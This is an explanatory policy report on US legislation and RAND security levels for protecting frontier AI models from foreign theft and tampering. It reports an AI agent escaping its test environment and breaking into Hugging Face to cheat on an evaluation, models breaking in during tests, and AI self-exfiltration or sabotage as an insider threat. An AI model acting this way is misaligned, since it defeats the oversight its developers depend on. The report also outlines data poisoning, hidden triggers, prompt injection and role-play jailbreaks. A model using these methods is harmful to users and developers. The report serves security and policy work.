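# Legislators' Proposals to Secure AI Models Against Foreign Adversaries

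## How foreign adversaries can attack an AI system, and what legislators can require

Legislators, most of them in the US Congress, have proposed rules to stop foreign adversaries from stealing, tampering with, copying or misusing advanced AI models. A foreign adversary is a hostile foreign state or a group working for one. A few of these rules are law, but most are still bills, and voluntary arrangements compete with them. The rules mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them, though each law defines "frontier" differently.

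Any rule to secure AI models against foreign adversaries must specify what a company has to protect and from whom, who sets the standard, who checks that the company meets it, and what happens if it doesn't. Those choices depend on what an AI system consists of and how an adversary would attack it.

### What there is to protect

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can then run the model. RAND, a US research organisation, describes weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because they carry the result of all the company's spending on data, research and computing. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Weights sit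 on servers that a company can count and guard, which gives the defender one advantage.

Methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, points out that source code, training recipes and design know-how are scattered over laptops, documents, chat channels and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, and workshop participants thought one could leak through an overheard phone call. Methods matter because better ones substitute for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

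A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had learned it before publication could have made all later models more useful, but would not have gained a model to run.

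Adversaries may also target the training data, which may attract saboteurs who want to alter it more than thieves who want to take it. Other targets are the servers and specialised chips that run the model, and the software that drives them. TechInformed reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified US systems, also includes outside services in its guidance on AI supply chains. A contractor may hold or have access to any of the other assets.

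The last asset is the model's behaviour in use, which an attacker can disrupt without stealing anything. The owner needs the model to do the job it was built for and to refuse prohibited requests.

### How the attacks work

Stealing weights looks much like other corporate data theft. A hacker tricks an engineer into revealing a password, uses the engineer's account to reach the server that holds the weights, and copies the file. An insider who already has access needs only a way to get the file out.

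According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a company may not notice a theft, or may notice and not disclose it. The Banks-Gillibrand bill on reporting thefts and insider threats addresses this gap.

Lesser breaches have already happened. In 2023 hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company designs its technology, though reportedly no training data or algorithms (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, 2024). SiliconANGLE (April 2026) reported that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, without permission. They reportedly got in with the login of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using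 details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting startup. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. Access to a model is less valuable than its weights, but a foreign intelligence service could get in the same way.

Tampering means secretly changing a model, its data or its software so that it misbehaves. One form is data poisoning, where the attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a cheap way to do this. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses. An attacker who buys a few of those domains can replace the pages with their own text, and the next developer to download the dataset trains on it. The resulting model may seem normal until a user types a trigger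 phrase that makes it drop its safeguards or write insecure code. Poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough, and the poisoned examples may be very hard to find in a large dataset.

An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger in a finished model and offer the model to others to build on. Researchers have shown that such triggers can survive both retraining by the new user and extra safety training.

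Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. If an employee of a defence contractor asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains instructions in invisible type to send the employee's recent files to an outside address, the assistant may send them. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The danger is greater with AI agents, which act on a model's output by running code or using other software.

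In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gives the model an input that gets it to ignore its safeguards. For example, if the model refuses to write a computer virus, the user might ask it to play a character who has no rules, and get the virus as part of the story.

Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, doesn't require a break-in either. The copier sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies, which can transfer much of the original's ability. Developers also use distillation legitimately, and the US government objects to copying that is done on an industrial scale and against the terms of use. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, names six Chinese companies. Bills against copying a model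 this way respond to the same activity.

Theft by hackers or insiders is an ordinary computer security problem. So are most attacks on the machines, although TechInformed notes that the NSA guidance treats AI chips as an extra way in, through their drivers and built-in software. The standard defences are limited access, careful hiring, separated networks and constant monitoring. Data poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaks and distillation are specific to AI because they exploit how models learn from data and respond to text, and they can succeed even against a company with excellent network security.

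To address theft, legislators can borrow existing security standards or point to RAND's security levels, a scale of attackers to defend against. They have less to borrow for attacks peculiar to AI. Vassilev and colleagues write that conventional scanning helps with some supply-chain risks but that detecting a poisoned model requires new approaches. A law's wording can also leave gaps, since a rule against breaking into computers may not cover someone who copies a model through a paid account.

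### Protecting the model and protecting the public

Bills on this subject often mix two aims, protecting the model from adversaries and protecting the public from adversaries who use the model. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work. A foreign hacker with an ordinary account who uses a chatbot to find holes in a power company's network may do the company great harm without doing anything to the model or causing its developer any loss.

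Protecting a model's weights from theft also protects the public. A developer that runs its own model can watch for abuse and close accounts. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

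In other cases, preventing theft and preventing misuse require different measures. Guarding a server room doesn't prevent jailbreaks. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has no secret weights to steal but can still be misused. The two aims can also conflict. Having outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities protects the public, but it also gives more people a login, and the login in the Mythos Preview case reportedly belonged to someone at a firm that does such testing.

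### What legislators can require

The tools run, roughly, from weak to strong.

| Tool | What it involves | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Members of Congress put questions to a company or an agency | Bad publicity, perhaps a hearing |
| Government guidance | An agency publishes recommended practice | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
| Contract condition | An agency buys only from firms that accept its security terms | The firm loses the contract |
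| Duty to publish or report | The company discloses its security plan, or tells the government about thefts | Whatever penalty the law attaches to silence or false statements |
| Outside audit | An independent firm checks the company's practice | A bad finding, and a penalty if the law provides one |
| Government testing | An agency examines the model itself, sometimes before release | Delay or refusal, if the law gives the agency that power |
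| Fine or ban | The state takes money, or forbids a product or activity | Enforcement in court |

The US government has used guidance more freely than any other tool. The NSA (2025) and partner agencies, including those from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued advice on protecting training data, such as using digital signatures to confirm that a change to the data is genuine. The NSA "encouraged" organisations to follow this advice, and NIST's catalogue of attacks states that it does not have "the force or effect of law". Guidance can still matter more than its place in the table suggests, because a later statute or contract can make it binding by citing it.

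Contract conditions can be demanding. According to TechInformed's summary, the NSA's supply-chain guidance suggests terms that let the customer audit the supplier and that restrict the supplier's use of the customer's data for training. But a developer that does not sell to the government can ignore such conditions. A duty to publish covers more developers but may require less of them, because the company often writes the plan it then has to follow, and an honest account of mediocre security could satisfy the law. The order of the table is not strict, since a frontier developer might fear losing Pentagon business more than a modest fine.

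A requirement's force also depends on the kind of document that contains it. A bill binds nobody until both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. An enacted law binds whomever it names until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down, but many enacted provisions only direct an agency to write a report or a plan, and put no duty on companies.

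The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US defence law. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so legislators attach provisions to it that might never pass alone. A provision in the House or Senate version is a proposal that negotiators can drop, but a provision in the enacted law has the same force as any other statute. Provisions of this kind typically direct the Secretary of Defense and affect companies mostly through Pentagon contracts.

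A president can issue an executive order without a vote of Congress, directing federal agencies in how they use powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already provide. An order can change what the government buys or tests within days, but it cannot create a new crime or fine by itself, and the next president can revoke it. Outside Washington, a California statute binds companies within that state's jurisdiction, and a European Union regulation applies directly in every member country.

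### Congress in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides (a California Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the co-chairs. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators with no formal power over bills. This one plans to draft proposals, endorse existing bipartisan bills and have developers and officials brief members after serious incidents.

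Seven of the 26 are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) calls that number notable because the White House has steadily opposed regulating AI.

The founders cite incidents in which AI models, not foreign adversaries, carried out the attacks. In July an experimental OpenAI agent, acting without human direction, left its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. Foreign adversaries are thus only part of what worries the caucus, and its short briefing paper puts more emphasis on protecting the public. In it, the caucus warns that AI tools have "drastically reduced the technical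 skills required for offensive cyber operations".

The next day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report by House committee chairmen that focuses on China. It compares Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through US networks because it was cheap and worked, and which cost billions of dollars to remove. It recommends, among other measures, sharing information about threats and penalizing those who extract abilities from American models.

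In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans said the United States should set safety guardrails for AI. But any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

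## RAND's security levels, a scale of attackers to defend against

A law can order a company to keep its model weights secure, but defences that stop an amateur hacker will not stop a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to define "secure enough". It sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an attack, then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should keep out. The top tier in section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 and the security goal in the EU's code of practice for AI models take a similar approach.

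### Five attackers, five levels

Each class describes a single operation, not a country, because an intelligence service may devote far more resources to one target than to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which specify the staff, time and budget for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
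| SL1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an employee's access |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
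| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though a lone employee has much less money and skill.

Security against states therefore starts at SL4. A company at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled engineer, but not an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. The wording is also more tentative at SL5. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations at the corresponding level of attack, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

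### The evidence behind the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and combined their views with published sources. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Others include bribery, getting a spy hired, and an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable that anyone can buy gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

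For the vast majority of routes, the researchers found a case in which someone had used the route against a real system. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with it against an average technology company. Each defensive measure went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes were judged infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so SL4 requires some defences that a company worried only about criminals would have no reason to buy.

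The scores are rounded expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about the upper levels, which matter most for a law on foreign adversaries. Some thought the SL3 list would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that it may be underestimating the threat, because most of the biggest state operations never become public.

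### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that a system at that level would probably need. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL5 also takes every measure on the lower lists. The demands grow quickly from level to level, as a few representative entries show.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from the outside world | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof hardware that can run the model but not release the weights |
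| Who gets in | At most 20 people can copy the weights | Guards on every route; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | Supervised access for everyone |
| Outgoing data | Limits on some ways of using the weights | A hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100, at least ten with hands-on experience of state hackers | As SL4, and also searching for unknown flaws in crucial software |
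| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer should hold even if every other layer has failed. Defending against states requires more of these layers because states hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data sealed off from the rest of the machine while processing it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI chips. It still falls short, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs aren't claimed to resist physical attacks on the hardware.

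RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5, the top level, "is currently not possible", and that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

### What a limit on outgoing data buys

The hardware limit relies on one advantage that the defender has, which is that weights are very large. Suppose they fill one terabyte, a size that some frontier models had already reached in 2024. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the time needed to send it out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

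- At 100 megabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief using the faster connection could start on Friday evening and finish long before anyone came to work on Monday. Over the slower one, the theft would have to go unnoticed for three months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. The slower connection can still carry useful work, because text takes up far less data than weights. One megabit a second is enough for around 20,000 English words a second.

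The example limit for SL4 is far tighter. It allows 5 percent of a terabyte, or 50 gigabytes, to leave each year. That is about 12,700 bits a second, and stealing the full terabyte at that rate would take 20 years. A cable that physically cannot carry data any faster enforces the limit even if hackers control every computer behind it.

The margin is smaller than these figures suggest, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits. If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights, a four-bit copy is a quarter of the size and would take 23 days to steal instead of 93. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. Stealing a quarter of the four-bit copy would take under six days. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were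 at most a tenth of their actual size.

Allowances for individual researchers can add up too. One suggestion for SL3 is to give each approved researcher a gigabyte of output a month and cap the number of accounts, for example at 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take a one-terabyte model in 20 months, or its four-bit copy in five. For a model of that size, the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month allows twelve times as much output as the SL4 example. SL5 relies more on requiring several people to approve each transfer out of the isolated network.

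The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or stealing a second copy from a badly guarded server. It also doesn't prevent distillation or the leak of a training method.

The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Who is right depends partly on what the model is for. At 12,700 bits a second, a protected setup can send out roughly 260 words a second. That may be enough for a research team, but a chatbot with millions of users would need many separately limited copies.

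### What others have built on the scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels, which covered model weights, to research methods. They list 44 attack routes, six of them specific to methods, such as reading over someone's shoulder, getting an engineer to reveal details in conversation, or exploiting what former employees know. The experts they consulted worried most about people, and rated some routes as feasible even for amateurs. A company can aim for different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. Protecting methods at the two highest levels would disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because it could mean restricting where researchers travel and who they talk to.

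The most detailed work on the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began in March 2025 and includes security engineers from frontier developers. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and new chip features take years to produce, so a company that starts preparing only when it needs SL5 will be too late.

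Thiergart and colleagues published the group's first draft standard in March 2026. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls, and covers only what SL5 adds. The draft requires the developer's whole network for its most sensitive models to have no connection to the outside. Within that network, the weights must sit in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave must be in a single building, with a hardware limit on outgoing data. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times.

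*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page by the taskforce's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, puts current best practice below SL5. The institute expects that, without a change of course, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. *AI Security Priorities* lists confidential computing, a tamper-proof module for weights and protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important things to develop. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

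### Where developers say they are

Developers use RAND's scale cautiously in their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic changed course in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful rivals.

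The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections and to fund ambitious security research. ASL-3 is the company's own label and is separate from RAND's SL3.

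In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models open to dangerous misuse. The new standard, "Security Level 2+", combines RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. SL3 is meant to stop broadly the same attackers. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept a lower level if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models, so weak security could count as good enough if it were common across the industry.

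Outside estimates put frontier AI companies at SL3 at best. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes their security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. *After Mythos*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, whereas a company that met SL3 should withstand most criminals. It is hard to tell which estimate is right because outsiders lack reliable ways to check what developers claim about their security, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) points out.

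### Could a law require a level?

Some writers want legislators to use the scale directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, then requiring stricter protections as models grow more capable. It gives RAND's levels as an example of the steps. RAND, however, offered its lists to inform security teams, and states that they are neither a complete standard nor "a compliance regime".

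It is hard to verify that a company meets a level, because a level is a forecast that a certain kind of attack would fail. An auditor can count security staff, inspect cables and check that the weights are on dedicated machines, but can't have 1,000 experts attack the company for several years to see whether they succeed. A company might adopt every measure RAND lists for a level and still have a hole in its defences, or it might reach the same security by other means. If a statute required only "SL4", the company and the regulator could disagree about whether the company had to adopt the listed measures or be able to stop the attacks.

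One answer is to write the levels out as specific controls, as Thiergart and colleagues have begun to do for SL5. Another is to require tests. The SL4 benchmark includes software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to send data out, and a team that attempts the theft by hand. A law could require a company to run such tests and show an auditor the results. But SL4 bars third parties from the protected setup, so an outside auditor would need an exception or would have to work from records.

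The case for audits also comes partly from people who sell them. Three employees of Irregular, a company that audits AI developers, helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. One of them, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the 2024 RAND report. Legislators should know about this financial interest, though it doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

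Tampering is a clearer gap, because RAND studied only the theft and copying of weights and deliberately left out data poisoning. A developer could follow the whole SL4 list and a foreign agent could still plant a hidden trigger in its model through the training data. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that China could use this method to sabotage models meant for US infrastructure or defence.

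Measures against theft help a little here, because limiting who has access to the weights also limits who can alter them. Thiergart and colleagues go further and make protection from tampering part of SL5. Under their draft, outside data stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review at least some of what the software flags. They also admit that the best available screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, so for now a law could require a developer to screen its data but could not sensibly require the screening to succeed.

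Developers may also object that the higher levels would severely hinder research. The problems start at SL3, because popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, which SL3 doesn't allow in ordinary working conditions. At SL5, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Training one model across several sites might become impossible if the huge amounts of data the sites must exchange had to travel on encrypted disks. Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut was neither necessary nor feasible.

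The reply is that few models would need this treatment. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind mainly a company close to automating AI research, which earns more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it. Less sensitive models and most experiments would stay outside the enclaves. Legislation could also remove the problem Anthropic raises, at least among the companies it binds, because a developer's domestic rivals would have to pay for better security too, though its foreign competitors would not.

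AI may also make the attacker classes out of date. RAND defined them in 2024 by people, months and dollars, and Nevo now expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If one hacker with $10,000 and a team of AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, a company that prepared only for SL2 attackers will face an SL3 attack.

The scale can partly account for hackers' use of AI. Each class covers operations "comparable to" a team of a certain size, so a hacker with enough AI help moves up a class. But the advice on who belongs in which class and which measures can stop them will go out of date, and RAND said from the start that its benchmarks would need correcting. A statute that copied the 2024 lists would therefore become outdated. A statute would last longer if it named the attacker to defend against and told an agency to keep the measures current, provided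 the agency did so.

Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model as an insider threat if it tries to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research. They expect defences against states to cover much of that danger, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it.

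## The NSA's AI Security Center and its duty to issue guidance

Section 6601 of the 2026 NDAA directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from "nation-state adversaries", but leaves the choice of defensive measures to the agency. The idea grew out of letters that a senator sent to AI companies in 2023, and it lost several of its more demanding parts before it became law.

### From a senator's letters to a security centre

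In April 2023 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the chief executives of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He gave them a month to answer 16 questions, which appear in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2023). Among other things, he asked how each company kept intruders out of its systems and models, screened inputs for prompt injection, and had handled past security incidents. He ended by asking the companies to name security problems unique to AI that policymakers should address.

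The letters were more about tampering than theft. Warner was worried about training data of doubtful origin, data poisoning, and inputs designed to make a model err. He didn't mention model weights or foreign governments. He told the companies that their own commitments would not be enough and that "some level of regulation is necessary in this field".

That summer the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by several AI companies. Warner thought the commitments left too much out, and in August he wrote to 13 companies. Six of them, including Apple and Mistral AI, had not publicly made the commitments (*Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures*, Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2023). He asked the other seven to extend their commitments to less capable models.

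In May 2024 Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill mostly required government agencies to collect information about AI's weaknesses. It put no duties on AI companies, despite Warner's talk of regulation.

The bill gave the agencies 180 days to start adapting two existing records of software flaws to AI. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as how serious the flaw is. Adapting them is harder than adding a new category, because AI flaws can differ from conventional ones. A conventional flaw usually belongs to particular versions of a program, and the maker can release a patch. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models and then stop working after an update, without anyone knowing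 quite why. The bill therefore also told the agencies to identify which features of AI flaws made the existing systems unsuitable, and to develop other procedures for those flaws.

The bill would have given NIST a year to set up a public database of security incidents. Companies and researchers could have voluntarily reported confirmed or suspected incidents, and NIST would have kept the victims anonymous unless they agreed to be named. The bill defined a security incident as an event that makes it easier for outsiders to manipulate an AI system, or to extract information about it through the way it operates. This definition describes jailbreaks and distillation well, but it fits the theft of weights from a server awkwardly, because the thief doesn't need to operate the model, although a copy would make it easier to find ways of manipulating the original.

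The bill would also have created an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the NSA. The centre's jobs would have included running a subsidised "test-bed", a secure environment where outside researchers could study companies' private models if the companies agreed.

The bill as a whole never passed, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists it as defunct. But Warner's committee put the security centre, including the test-bed, into section 505 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025* (2024), a draft of the yearly law for the intelligence agencies. Congress passed the final version in December 2024 as part of that year's defence act, but it omitted the test-bed and included no instruction to coordinate with NIST.

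The rest became section 6504 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, which gives the centre two jobs. The first is to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The second is to promote secure adoption of AI among defence contractors and the managers of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer systems. The NSA's director may add other functions.

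The NSA had already opened the centre in September 2023 and started on both jobs, according to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024). In practice, section 6504 mainly protected the centre from closure. The director can't close it before December 2027, and must send the congressional intelligence committees the reasons at least six months before closing it.

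### Three versions of the next step

Section 6504 did not clearly cover the theft of a model. In June 2025, Representatives Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, both from Illinois, led a group that introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, which would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, S. 3202, on 19 November. Section 6601 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), which amended section 6504, became law 29 days later, on 18 December. Much of its wording is close to the Senate bill's.

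| | House bill (H.R. 3919) | Senate bill (S. 3202) | Enacted law (section 6601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Advanced AI that would pose a "grave national security threat" if stolen | The same, plus the AI supply chain | "Advanced" AI, undefined, plus the AI supply chain |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | The same, with a focus on foreign ones | "Nation-state adversaries" |
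| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft in the main duty; theft and sabotage in the details |
| Government-run AI | The NSA must study it | Not included | Not included |
| Working with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Form | An unclassified part is required | Unclassified guidance is required | Classified or unclassified |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

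Both bills let the NSA's director decide which AI is dangerous enough to cover, and give examples such as systems that match human experts in biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or improving themselves. Section 6601 has no such test. Because no company has to do anything as a result, the vagueness matters less than it would in a law with penalties. But the NSA could satisfy Section 6601 with general advice about AI and never address the special problems of frontier developers.

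The bills define theft broadly, covering both model weights and "core algorithmic insights", which can leak in a conversation. The methods of theft include "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover distillation, or copying a model through its answers. Section 6601 doesn't define theft, so the NSA has to decide whether distillation counts.

The House bill's playbook would not cover a foreign agent who planted a hidden trigger in a model but stole nothing. RAND's security levels have the same gap. The Senate bill would cover this attack by adding sabotage. Section 6601 is less clear, because its main duty is to develop guidance against "technology theft", while the list of what the NSA must examine covers "theft or sabotage". Read as a whole, the section includes tampering, but the agency could cite the main duty to justify guidance that covers only theft.

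The Senate bill also lists safeguards that the guidance must discuss:

- procedures to protect weights
- vetting of staff
- control of network access
- measures against espionage

The House bill has a similar list only in its most unusual part, which concerns government-run AI. That part would require the NSA to identify any security levels that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI. The NSA would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI "in a highly secure governmental environment", including how the government would vet staff, decide on their security clearances and respond to emergencies.

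Under a separate clause, the part about levels of security doesn't authorise or require any regulation. The study would not have committed the government to anything, but it would have addressed a question RAND left open. RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5. If that help means putting researchers through security clearance and moving them to a government site, Congress might want to know the cost and the delay before it has to decide in a hurry. Neither the Senate bill nor section 6601 includes the study.

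The House bill also requires the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect AI models from states, a description that fits RAND. The Senate bill adds the national laboratories and university research centres, but limits the NSA's review of companies' security documents to public ones.

### What section 6601 makes the NSA do

The director "shall" identify the vulnerabilities of advanced AI, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't have, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary build its own AI or compromise American systems. The director must also identify strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" when foreign states attack. Those five verbs follow the original functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The director "shall" also publish the resulting guidance.

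The director "may" work with companies, researchers and other agencies on a voluntary basis, and may provide them with computing resources for this work. The director also "may" update the guidance. The NSA could therefore write the guidance without consulting any frontier developers and never revise it, even as AI made attackers more capable.

The director chooses which agencies, researchers and companies should receive the guidance, and can issue it at a classified level. A secret document sent to a handful of companies could therefore satisfy the law's requirement to "publish" guidance, without the public knowing that the document exists.

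Section 6601 has no deadline and requires no report to Congress. A public version of the final report would have been due by mid-September 2026 under the House bill's timetable and on 18 December 2026 under the Senate's, counting from the day section 6601 became law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* gives agencies further instructions for carrying out the 2026 law. It does not mention section 6601, though it sets deadlines for many other tasks, from a study of drones at the border to a report on Treasury networks.

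The same statement includes an example of how easily an agency can neglect an order from Congress. The previous year's law told the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The committees found that the group still didn't exist and that the intelligence agencies had not responded to repeated inquiries. The committees ordered the two officials to create it within 30 days and to give a briefing within 60. Section 6601 sets no date after which the committees could call the NSA late.

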